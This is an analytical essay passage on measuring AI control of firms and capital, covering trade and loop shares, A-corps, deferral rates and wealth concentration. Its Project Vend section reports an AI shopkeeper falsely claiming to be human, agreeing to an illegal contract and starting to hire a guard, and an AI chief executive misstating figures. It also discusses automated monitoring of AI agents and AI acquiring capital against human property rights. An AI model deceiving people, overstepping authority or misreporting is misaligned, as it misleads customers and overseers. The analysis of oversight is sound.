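internal trade share = AI-run firms' sales to other AI-run firms ÷ AI-run firms' total sales.

An ordinary supply chain can score highly on this measure. Suppose an AI-run mine sells $20 of ore to an AI-run steel mill, which sells $50 of steel to an AI-run carmaker, which sells a $100 model car to a household. Total sales are $170, of which $70 are between AI-run firms, so the internal trade share is 41 percent, even though all three firms' work goes into something a person wanted. If the mill then splits into two companies and the first sells unfinished steel to the second for $35, the share rises to 51 percent.

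Inputs that businesses buy from one another make up more than 40 percent of the gross output of US industries. When AI-run firms do only 1 percent of business purchasing, the internal trade share (the share of AI-run firms' sales that go to other AI-run firms) would therefore be about 0.4 percent. If AI ran every firm and nothing else changed, the share would be over 40 percent. This hundredfold increase would come entirely from the growth in the number of AI-run firms.

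Dividing the share by its expected value removes this effect:

trade preference = internal trade share ÷ (fraction of sales that go to businesses × AI-run firms' part of business purchases).

If 40 percent of all sales go to businesses and AI-run firms do 10 percent of business purchasing, the expected share of AI-run firms' sales going to other AI-run firms is 4 percent. An actual share of 12 percent would give a preference of 3, meaning that AI-run firms sell to each other three times as much as expected by chance. That could be the start of a production web, or AI-run firms could be concentrated in a few industries that have always traded with each other, such as chips and data centers. The preference should therefore be compared with that of human-run firms in the same industries.

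Even a strong trade preference wouldn't show whom the firms produce for. National accounts are more useful for this. For example, an AI-run mine might sell all its ore to an AI-run robot maker for $100, and the robot maker might sell all its robots back to the mine for $100. If the robots wear out within the year, accountants treat them as an input, and the two firms together add nothing to GDP. If the robots last for years, they count as investment, and the two firms add $100 to GDP. A closed production web can therefore raise GDP only by investing, and in the accounts it would look like an investment boom that never led to more consumption.

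The household consumption share would eventually fall in that case, but only once the web was a large part of the economy. A more targeted measure would be

loop share = AI-run firms' investment in goods that AI-run firms make ÷ AI-run firms' value added.

The loop share is 100 percent for the mine and the robot maker, and zero for the three firms in the car example. A high loop share, like a low household consumption share, is worrying only if it persists after growth has slowed.

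Nobody can calculate any of these measures yet, because no public register records which firms AI runs.

### Who must own, direct and answer for a company

Company law mostly assumes that people are in charge. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Delaware's rule that every director of a corporation must be a natural person, or human being. British companies need at least one human director. A company's own assets normally pay for the harm it does, and its owners lose only what they invested. Directors can be personally liable if they neglect their duties.

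These rules don't prevent a human director from doing whatever an AI system recommends. Some lawmakers want stricter rules. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies to recognize AI as a legal person, and Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Such laws would make AI ownership harder, but a company would still comply if its human directors approved everything an AI system recommended. If anything, the laws would make official records a less useful indicator of human influence, because every company would list human directors, however few decisions those directors made.

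Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software could come to control a company with no owner. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, the legal term for an LLC's owner. The person then adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and withdraws. Many statutes dissolve an LLC that stays without members for some time, often 90 days, but Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this. The company would go on holding property and signing contracts on the program's instructions.

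In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, disputes Bayern's reading of the statutes. A court might well agree with Scherer, since legislators hardly meant to create ownerless companies. But a court would first have to learn that such a company existed. A company without members could be hard to spot, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a rule that would have made them report who ultimately owns or controls them.

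Arbel and colleagues propose letting AI systems run companies openly, to address the problem of holding anyone responsible when AI agents cause harm. In their opening example, a user's assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection, and the copies consult agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI calls because the new connection ran through a defense contractor's network, but the agents involved either blame each other or no longer exist.

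One proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like any company, an A-corp could own property, sign contracts and be sued. AI systems would run it, but its owners would have to be identifiable people. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, and the manager could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. The law would recognize an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. Every action could then be traced to an owner, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

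The certificate is also supposed to give AI systems a reason to avoid causing harm. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI systems need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so an AI manager would share permissions only with systems whose goals it trusted. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and go out of business. Each surviving A-corp would act like a single agent with consistent goals, and would avoid causing harm because paying damages would leave it with less to spend on those goals.

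The requirement for human owners protects people's influence more than any other part of the design. It rules out AI ownership, at least in law, and if profits reach the owners, households will have money to spend. But the design intentionally comes close to paper ownership. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers' goals to differ somewhat from those of the people they serve, and they rely on competition to select A-corps that use their resources well for their own goals. An A-corp that paid high dividends would have less left to grow with than a rival that kept the money. Owners could choose to invest in the one that paid more, so competition doesn't have to work against them, but this depends on whether an owner can take the certificate back without ruining the company. If taking it back would cost most of the company's value, few owners would do it.

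A-corps would make measurement much easier. A register would list them, and whenever both sides of a contract presented A-corp certificates, statisticians would know that two AI-run firms had traded. They could then calculate the internal trade share and the loop share from records instead of surveys. But Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and a firm could avoid the register by hiring a human director and letting AI run an ordinary company.

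### What happened when AI ran a shop

Small trials give a more concrete idea of how much a firm can leave to AI. The best known is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes instructions that call the model "the owner of a vending machine", tell it to make a profit, and warn that it will go bankrupt if its balance drops below zero. Claude could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers, but people owned the shop.

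The AI shopkeeper lost money in the first phase, in 2025. It was good at finding suppliers, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire" the model for the job.

The second phase went much better. By December 2025 the business had shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had become rare, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models and better tools helped. One of the most effective changes was to make the shopkeeper follow a procedure, checking prices and delivery times before it made an offer.

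Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, neither of which brought in revenue. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. One of its motivational messages misstated the gap to its revenue target by $64. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots, so having one approve the other's decisions provided little extra oversight.

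The trial is useful here because the record shows who decided what.

| Matter | Who decided or acted |
|---|---|
| Prices, products and suppliers | AI, following procedures that people wrote |
| Purchases | AI proposed them, and a person checked before each one |
| Opening in New York and London | Anthropic, after requests from staff |
| Appointing the chief executive | Anthropic |
| A contract to buy onions at a fixed future price | AI agreed, until an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts |
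| Hiring a security guard for $10 an hour | AI began to negotiate, until an employee objected |
| Deliveries and stocking shelves | People |

AI ran the daily operations, while people made the strategic decisions and could still overrule it. When a customer persuaded the shopkeeper that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive, the project's overseers put Cash back in charge. That was easy in a small business with a few fridges, but it would be harder in a company where only the AI knew the suppliers.

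Anthropic says the agents needed "a great deal of human support" but doesn't say how many hours. It also handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found creative ways to get free goods, including a PlayStation 5. Office customers who like testing AI systems are probably harder on a shopkeeper than ordinary customers, though they are also unusually tolerant of late deliveries.

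Future trials should report two measures of human help. The first is the ordinary work that people still do, such as deliveries, as a fraction of the work a human-run shop would need. If a shop usually takes 30 hours of human work a week and the AI-run shop takes 10, AI has replaced two-thirds of the work. The second is how many of the AI's decisions people reversed, such as agreeing to an illegal contract, and how much money those decisions would have cost. This second measure indicates how much people still run the business, which hours spent on deliveries do not show.

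### Anthropic's index as a worked case

Larger companies would need a measure of the fraction of major decisions that AI makes, which is one of the metrics Kulveit and colleagues list. No standard version exists. The closest published measure is an Anthropic index that tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its own AI, Claude. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index in September 2026. Anthropic intended it to show how fast AI development is becoming automated, not who controls the company, but it has many of the problems that a measure of corporate decisions would have.

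The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL0, AI has no part in a task. At AL3, it does large parts under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic calls "leading" the task. At AL5, it finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution with no human involved. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

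News coverage can easily misstate such figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90 percent of their work. But the 90 percent includes the 26 percent that Claude leads, so collaboration at AL3 covers roughly 64 percent.

**The 26 percent is a share of a total that can grow.** AI can raise its share by doing extra work, even if people keep all of theirs. Suppose people led 100 tasks a week in February and still lead the same 100 in August, while Claude leads 35 new tasks that nobody had time for before. Claude then leads 26 percent of tasks (35 ÷ 135). Some of the actual increase probably came from extra work, since AI makes many small experiments worth running, but the index alone doesn't measure how much.

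The total also doesn't show what kind of work AI leads. Epoch AI has proposed a detailed list of the tasks in AI research, which would separate writing the code for an experiment from deciding which experiment to run next. If writing code is 40 percent of the work and Claude leads 60 percent of that, it reaches 26 percent overall by leading only about 3 percent of everything else. People would then still be choosing nearly all the experiments. A separate figure for choosing experiments would be a far better indicator of who directs the research, even if it moved only from 2 to 4 percent while the total stayed the same.

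**Ratings by AI.** Anthropic had its own models rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Small errors matter because so much of the work is at AL3, the level just below AL4. If the raters wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4 and made no other mistakes, about 7 of the 26 points would come from that error. This possibility casts more doubt on the 26% figure than on the increase since February. Raters with the same bias would have produced a noticeable figure in February too, unless little of the work was at AL3 then or Anthropic changed the rating model in between. People could check a random sample of the ratings, and they should do so without knowing what the AI decided.

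**Human supervision.** Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that people can review very little of this work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at a time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second automated system reviewed transcripts afterwards. It flagged about 100,000 a week and escalated about 50 to people, according to Mint. Business Today reports that one to two transcripts per thousand were flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore reviewed about one in every one to two million transcripts through this system.

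But this monitoring is for dangerous behavior, and the figures don't include reviews by the people who assign tasks to Claude, who presumably look at the results. They also don't include how often supervisors reject or substantially change what Claude does when it leads. "Leads" means something quite different if they do so in 20 percent of tasks rather than 0.1 percent.

People will probably supervise work less closely as AI does more of it. The Decoder reports that human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and that in one of the company's scenarios, 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while humans stay in control of the direction. Each person would then direct the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 workers. In an eight-hour day, they would have about five minutes to review each worker's output at the low end and 29 seconds at the high end. People could still set the goals,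 but they would have to trust that most of the work served those goals.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Surveying staff instead of reading records isn't obviously better. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the sample size and question framing of a survey on how staff use the models, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Any company that reported AI's part in its decisions would have similar reasons for secrecy, and most would be less willing than Anthropic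 to let an evaluator in.

### When an accepted recommendation is really a decision

A record of who signed a decision can overstate or understate human influence. Suppose AI makes recommendations on 200 major decisions at each of two companies, and each company follows 198 of them, an acceptance rate of 99 percent. Suppose also that managers wrote down what they would do before seeing each recommendation. At the first company, they had reached the same conclusion as the AI in 198 cases and followed their own judgment in the other two. At the second, they had disagreed with the AI in 40 cases and gave way in 38 of them. Managers at the first company are still making the decisions, but at the second the AI decides nearly all the cases where it and the managers disagree.

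This suggests using a deferral rate:

deferral rate = P(company follows the AI | the manager's earlier choice was different).

The figure is zero at the first company and 95 percent at the second. Managers would only need to write down their choices for a random sample of decisions, but the first company would need a very large sample because disagreements there are so rare.

A high deferral rate can be sensible, because the AI may have better information or its reasons may have convinced the manager. Planted errors, described earlier, can help distinguish sensible deference from rubber-stamping. If managers who disagree with the AI give way 95 percent of the time when it is right but only 10 percent of the time when its recommendation contains a planted mistake, they are using their judgment. A rate of 95 percent in both cases means they are rubber-stamping.

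AI can also decide a great deal without overruling anyone. When an AI system prepares the three options that a board chooses from, the board's vote matters only if the options differ in ways the directors care about. An auditor could ask directors to name an option they would have liked to consider and check how often it was on the list. If an AI system's plan takes effect unless someone objects within an hour, most of the apparent consent may come from people who were too busy to review the plan in time.

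The remaining problem is how to define a major decision. Suppose AI makes 45 decisions worth $2 million each and people make five worth $200 million each. AI makes 90 percent of the decisions but only 8 percent by value. Weighting by value seems better, but companies sometimes make a large decision in many small pieces. A retailer with $10 billion of sales that lets software raise its prices by an average of 1 percent has made a decision worth about $100 million, even though no one chose the overall increase. The rule that governs those price changes should therefore count as one major decision, attributed to whoever can change it.

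### The measures in the five cases

The number of AI-run firms could be high in any of the five cases, if only because AI makes it cheap to register companies and run small web shops. Their share of value added is more informative. It should stay low under ordinary productivity growth, since people would still make the main decisions in most large companies, even if they took a lot of advice from AI.

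All of these measures would probably look the same whether ownership was broad or narrow. In either case, AI might propose nearly everything that companies do, and owners who disagreed would get their way. The deferral rate doesn't indicate whether there are a hundred such owners or a hundred million.

The deferral rate is most useful for detecting paper ownership, in which a company follows its AI's recommendations even when its human owners or directors disagree. Other indicators could miss this. Company registers would list human owners and directors, the internal trade share could be no higher than in an ordinary supply chain, and the loop share could be low because the owners still received and spent their dividends. The test has to include decisions about goals, such as which products to stop making, because an AI system that controls a company's direction might still defer to people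 on minor matters such as office furniture.

Under AI ownership, the loop share should rise as AI-run firms keep more of their income and spend it on machines made by other AI-run firms. The loop share could miss firms that spend the money on something else, such as land. A deferral rate would no longer mean much, because a company without owners or directors may have nobody whose disagreement could be recorded.

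## Who owns capital, and whether owners control it

As the labor share falls, people's incomes depend less on what they earn and more on what they own. If all capital earns the same return, then for any group of people

share of income = labor share × group's part of all pay + capital share × group's part of all capital.

Suppose the poorer half of households receives 25 percent of pay and owns 2 percent of capital, while the richest 1 percent receive 8 percent of pay and own a third of capital.

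| Labor share | Poorer half's share of income | Richest 1 percent's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 18% |
| 30% | 9% | 26% |
| 5% | 3% | 32% |

Between the first row and the last, the poorer half loses four-fifths of its income share, although nobody has bought or sold any capital. Output would have to grow fivefold for that half to earn as much as before. In *The New Inequality*, Krugman (2026) argues that ownership is already the main reason US inequality has risen since 2000, and that differences in education explain little of the rise.

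### How much the richest own

A top wealth share is the net worth (assets minus debts) of the richest 1 percent of households divided by that of all households. An equity share is the same ratio for company shares alone.

The main US source on who owns capital is the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve has run in a consistent way every three years since 1989, according to its *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). A random sample would include very few rich people, so the Fed uses tax records to find more of them. The survey leaves out everyone on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans.

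In the 2025 survey, the top 1 percent of families held about a third of all wealth, the top 10 percent held nearly three-quarters, and the bottom half held 2 percent, according to a speech by Barr reported in The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*. The Ritz Herald's *Typical U.S. Family Income Jumps 7 Percent While the Average Falls* reports that median net worth rose 2 percent after inflation from 2022, to $215,900, while average net worth rose 7 percent, to $1.24 million. The share of families owning any stock fell from 58 percent to 56 percent.

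Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) objects to the Fed's summary because median net worth in the poorest quarter of families fell by 56 percent. The summary and that figure can both be accurate. If each of the roughly 34 million families in that quarter had $4,000 and lost 56 percent of it, the total loss would be about $76 billion, or 0.04 percent of US household wealth. The share of wealth held by the richest families would hardly change, even though many poor families would have lost most of their wealth, so top wealth shares are a poor warning of absolute disempowerment.

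The Fed also publishes quarterly figures that combine the survey with national balance sheets, which provide the total for each kind of asset (St. Louis Fed, *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). By this measure, the top 1 percent's share of wealth rose from 22.8 percent in the third quarter of 1989 (Duren, *As the 1 percent get richer*) to a record 32.5 percent in the latest figures, when the bottom half held 2.3 percent (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). Most of the rise came before modern AI. The trend flattened in the late 2010s and early 2020s, then turned up again with three years of stock market gains (The Straits Times, *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*).

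Timing could explain part of why the quarterly share is at a record while the survey found little change. The survey took place in 2025, and household wealth rose by $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, mostly because of share prices, according to *Felix Nikolas Prehn*, a promotional Market Realist page that relays Fed data. The quarterly figures also came out in September, before the Fed published the new survey, so they probably still rely on the 2022 survey to estimate who owns what, and the Fed may revise them.

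Stock prices strongly affect the top 1 percent's share of wealth because the rich own most of the stock. The top 1 percent own 50.9 percent of corporate stock and mutual funds, and the bottom half own 0.6 percent, according to Market Realist. If the top 1 percent own 32 percent of all wealth and 51 percent of stock, and stock makes up 40 percent of wealth, a 20 percent rise in stock prices would increase their share of wealth to 33.4 percent if nothing else changed. A 40 percent fall would reduce it to 28.4 percent. AI investment drove much of the 2025 stock market gain, according to CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap*, so the record wealth gap partly reflects what investors expect AI companies to earn. A crash would reduce the top 1 percent's share of wealth without giving anyone else more say over the economy.

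### The dispute over tax data

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2016) estimated wealth by dividing the investment income that people report to the tax authorities by a rate of return. Someone who reports $60,000 of interest has $2 million if the rate is 3 percent, but $6 million if it is 1 percent. They used the same rate for everyone within each type of asset and estimated that the top 0.1 percent of households held 22 percent of wealth in 2012, up from 7 percent in 1978.

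Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick (2023) object that rich people earn higher interest than others, so applying a single rate to everyone exaggerates their wealth. Using different rates for different groups, they estimate that the top 0.1 percent held about 15 percent of wealth in 2016. Saez and Zucman have since adjusted their method, which narrowed the gap between the estimates. The critics seem right about interest rates, but they also find that concentration has risen since the 1980s, so the disagreement is about how much it has risen.

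Economists also disagree about what counts as wealth. Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin find that the share of wealth held by the richest people has risen much less if future Social Security benefits are included. Those benefits help people pay for food and housing, so an index of living standards should count them. But people can't sell them or vote with them at company meetings, and Congress can change them, so they add much less to people's influence over what companies do.

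### Who owns the AI companies

The wealth shares above do not separate out AI companies, and private companies do not have to publish a full list of their owners. Their disclosures suggest that ownership and control are already largely separate in the AI industry.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. Later fundraising will have changed those figures. The foundation appoints the company's directors, so it has much more power than its stake alone would give it. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the right to choose most of the board. Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no votes.

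The chip makers have a more conventional mix of shareholders. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, owns less than 4 percent of the company, and large fund managers hold bigger stakes for their clients. Taiwan's government owns about 6 percent of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Anyone with an index fund therefore owns a little of these companies, but the bottom half of households have very little money in index funds.

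### Trammell and Patel's argument

Trammell and Patel expect the labor share to approach zero, and they argue that full automation would also make wealth ever more concentrated. In their account, accumulating capital limited inequality in the past because it lowered the return on capital and raised wages, and it would no longer do so under full automation.

On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put US income at 0.42 before redistribution, wealth at 0.75 and publicly traded stock at over 0.9. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to the level of wealth inequality, 0.75. They expect income inequality to go higher, perhaps to 0.95, because real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and a cheap house contributes nothing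 to building robots or running data centers. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

**Saving.** Inequality would stabilize at that high level if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. But the rich save more. When all income comes from capital,

growth of wealth = rate of return × fraction of income saved.

With a return of 10 percent, a family that saves 90 percent of its income grows its wealth by 9 percent a year, and one that saves half grows it by 5 percent. If both start with $1 million, after 50 years the first has about $74 million and the second about $11 million. This premise seems the most solid, since some people will always save more than others. But the gap keeps compounding only if the same families stay thrifty, and heirs often don't.

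Large investors can also earn higher returns, because they can afford better advice and can buy into private companies before the public can. Trammell and Patel note that private firms' part of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Their example of a company closed to ordinary savers was xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. SpaceX, which had since taken over xAI, went public in June 2026, and Musk became the first trillionaire, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*. Ordinary savers can now buy the shares, but they missed the growth before the listing. Trammell and Patel accept that AI might narrow this gap by making private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

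**Inheritance.** Founders of new companies now regularly displace old fortunes, and heirs waste some of what they inherit. If AI systems start the companies instead, newcomers lose their main way of joining the richest. Family trusts can already stop heirs from spending the capital, and Trammell and Patel expect more families to use them. A family that squandered its capital could not earn it back by working.

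They conclude that a progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme, and that countries would need to coordinate it because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 percent, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At 100 percent, this takes a year or less.

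Wealth is concentrating more slowly than this argument may suggest. The top 1 percent's share has risen from 22.8 to 32.5 percent since 1989, which means the group's wealth has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, although the people in the group have changed over that time. At the same pace, their share would be about 48 percent in 50 years. If automation widened the growth gap to 3 points a year, it would be 68 percent.

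Albrecht replies that taxing capital hurts workers as long as their work still matters, because investors respond by building less of it. Suppose workers earn 60 and owners 40 of an output of 100, the elasticity of substitution is 1, and savers insist on the same return after tax. Ignoring depreciation, a 20 percent tax on capital income then shrinks the capital stock by 31 percent. Wages drop to about 52 and the tax raises about 7, so workers end up with less than 60 even if they receive all the revenue. This is a good objection to taxing capital early, though it depends on savers refusing a lower return. It does not apply to people who have neither wages nor capital, since they would receive nothing without the tax. Albrecht also treats inequality as the split between workers and owners, which he calls a big assumption. This leaves out inequality among owners, which most of Trammell and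 Patel's premises concern.

Thomas Piketty, whose work inspired the argument, told the news service Stateline that "there's nothing natural about this" and that politics can change course quickly. The same article, which The Spokesman-Review carried, also offers a little evidence on whether the rich flee taxes. After a campaign began for a one-time tax on California's billionaires, at least 12 left the state in the first part of 2026, but 23 others moved there or became billionaires there. These figures only cover where billionaires live, though, and Trammell and Patel worry about where new factories go.

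The analyst Ben Thompson doubts that stable property law would survive in a world where AI does everything, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. This is a fair criticism of Trammell and Patel's forecast, but it isn't reassuring, because even the richest owners could lose their influence if courts no longer protect property.

### Capital that no person owns

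A top share can stay the same while people as a whole lose most of their capital, because it usually compares people only with one another. Their part of everything depends on a second number:

top 1 percent's part of all capital = top 1 percent's share of human wealth × people's part of all capital.

In both economies below, the richest 1 percent hold a third of the wealth that people own. In the second economy, entities that AI systems control for their own purposes hold 40 percent of all capital.

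| | First economy | Second economy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent's share of human wealth | 33% | 33% |
| AI-held part of all capital | 0% | 40% |
| Top 1 percent's part of all capital | 33% | 20% |
| Everyone else's part of all capital | 67% | 40% |

The top share, as usually calculated, is the same in both economies, even though people in the second have lost two-fifths of the capital. Calculating it as a share of all capital would be more misleading on its own, because it would fall from 33 to 20 percent and look like progress toward equality. Statisticians should report the share of all capital that people own alongside the usual top share.

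Current statistics might credit AI-held capital to people. US statisticians estimate households' shareholdings largely as a remainder, after subtracting what companies, funds, governments and foreigners hold. Shares that belonged to an unregistered AI-run entity could end up in that remainder. The Fed would then divide them among households in the same proportions as other shares. This would attribute most of them to the rich, so AI ownership would look like rising inequality among people.

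Growiec and colleagues describe how a mixed economy of human and AI owners could develop. At first, human-owned companies collect the income from AI. Later, AI systems administer that income, perhaps because managers, to stay competitive, gave them the authority, and they start to accumulate machines and computers of their own. Suppose AI-held capital starts at 1 percent of the total and grows by 10 percent a year, while human-owned capital grows by 3 percent. People still own 79 percent after 50 years, but only 12 percent after 100. By then their capital is 19 times its starting size, so they would have lost power relative to AI without losing any absolute wealth.

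It might not stay that way. Growiec and colleagues point out that the two economies would share one planet, so they could come into conflict over land, energy and minerals, and AI systems might stop respecting human property rights.

The same paper notes that, for a country's own population, AI ownership and foreign ownership have identical effects on the distribution of income, so the way statisticians measure foreign ownership is a useful precedent for measuring AI ownership. Ireland's statistics office publishes an adjusted national income figure that excludes much of what multinational companies earn there for foreign owners. The adjusted figure is less than two-thirds of Irish GDP. Statisticians could subtract the income of entities owned by AI in the same way if they could identify those entities.

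In Bayraktar's model, the return on household savings is the ordinary return on capital plus households' share of the extra profit from automation. If the ordinary return is 5 percent and automation profits equal another 4 percent of the capital stock, households earn 9 percent when they own all of those profits and 6 percent when they own a quarter.

Universal basic capital, a proposed remedy for concentrated ownership, would give everyone a stake in companies. Growiec and colleagues favor it partly because the payments would grow automatically with the capital stock. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate the stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. But in the example above, dividing all human-owned capital equally after 100 years would still leave people with only 12 percent of all capital. Because people could not sell their stakes, they would need some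 other way to influence the companies, such as votes.

### Owning a company without controlling it

Owners lost much of their control over large companies long before AI. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest nonfinancial US corporations. They concluded that managers controlled 44 percent of them, with 58 percent of the group's wealth, because shareholders were too numerous and scattered to act together.

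Shareholders in such companies still had some influence because they could sell their shares, and a low share price could attract a buyer who would replace the managers. Passive shareholders in an AI-run company therefore don't prove that people have lost influence. To judge that, we should compare what shareholders can get the AI to do with what they could get human managers to do.

Index funds have brought scattered shareholder votes back together in the hands of fund managers. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2019) estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Savers in these funds receive the returns, but most have left the voting to the managers. Some funds now let savers choose a voting policy. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on its board because the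 big fund managers backed some of its candidates. Millions of savers who together owned far more of the company had no direct part in the decision.

People with traditional pensions have even less say. The fund owns the shares and promises the worker a fixed income, so the worker can't vote the shares, sell them or pick different ones.

Some companies give founders extra votes, so a founder can control a company while owning a small part of it. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder needs only a little over 9 percent of the shares for a majority. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes at Meta with roughly 13 percent of the shares. Wealth statistics would show that other shareholders own most of the company, but not that he can outvote them.

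Public wealth funds can spread ownership in a way that household statistics don't measure. Suppose a public fund owns a quarter of all capital, and households own the rest in the proportions given at the start of this section. If statisticians credited each citizen with an equal share of the fund, the richest 1 percent would have about 25 percent of capital instead of 33, and the poorer half would have 14 percent instead of 2.

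Citizens control such a fund only through politics, and using that control can be expensive. Norway's fund excludes some companies, such as tobacco producers, on ethical grounds. In November 2025, parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell some of the largest technology companies. Norwegians could still choose to sell those shares, but AI had made them so valuable that few politicians wanted to.

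A measure of owners' control should therefore include the price of using it:

cost of overruling = fall in a company's value if its owners impose their own plan ÷ its value under the AI's plan.

Suppose the owners of a $100 billion company want it to stop selling a product. If stopping would cost $1 billion, they have real control. If it would cost $60 billion because only the AI system can run the rest of the business, they have very little, whatever their legal rights. Researchers could estimate this cost from how share prices react when shareholders win a vote that management opposed. They should also check whether the company then does what shareholders voted for, because many US shareholder votes are only advisory.

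### Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centric industries

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how wealth is distributed between AI-heavy and human-centric industries. The simplest measure would be the market value of AI-heavy industries divided by that of human-centric ones. A growing ratio would mean that investors expect a larger share of the economy's future profits to come from companies that need few people.

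It is hard to decide which businesses count as AI-heavy. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, but human engineers design them with AI's help. A hospital may use AI for every scan and still employ thousands of nurses. Pay as a percentage of value added would be a more objective test, but it would put oil fields and office buildings in the AI-heavy group.

Market values also change with investors' mood. Suppose chip companies and care homes each earn $10 billion a year. If investors pay 40 times earnings for the chip companies and 10 times for the care homes, the ratio is 4. If enthusiasm for AI fades and they pay 10 times for both, the ratio drops to 1, even though both industries operate as before. Public schools have no market value, so the ratio would also leave out much of the human-centric economy.

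A more useful measure would be the share of AI-heavy companies owned by the poorest 90% of households, including through pensions. Moritz Kuhn, an economist quoted by The Straits Times, describes US inequality as "a race between the housing market and the stock market". If AI makes companies more valuable while most families' wealth stays in their homes, those families will fall behind even if house prices hold up. This measure would help distinguish broad from narrow ownership, but it would not show whether the owners had any control.

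### Ownership in the five cases

| Case | Top share among people | People's part of all capital | Owners' ability to change what companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary productivity growth | High, as now, or changing slowly | Nearly all | Moderate, mostly through managers and funds |
| Broad ownership | Low | Nearly all | High |
| Narrow ownership | Very high | Nearly all | High for a few people |
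| Paper ownership | Low or high | Nearly all in law | Very low |
| AI ownership | Low or high | Falling | Limited to what people still own |

The top wealth share is the best of these measures for telling broad from narrow ownership, but it should come with an estimate of who holds the votes, because votes can be much more concentrated than wealth. It also can't show whether broad ownership gives people control or exists only on paper. To find that out, researchers would need to know how hard it is for owners to overrule whoever manages their capital, which nobody publishes.

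Inequality among people could fall if AI-held entities came to own AI companies. The richest households own most of the shares in these companies, so they would lose the most at first. Other people would not have gained, but only a separate count of human-owned capital would show this.
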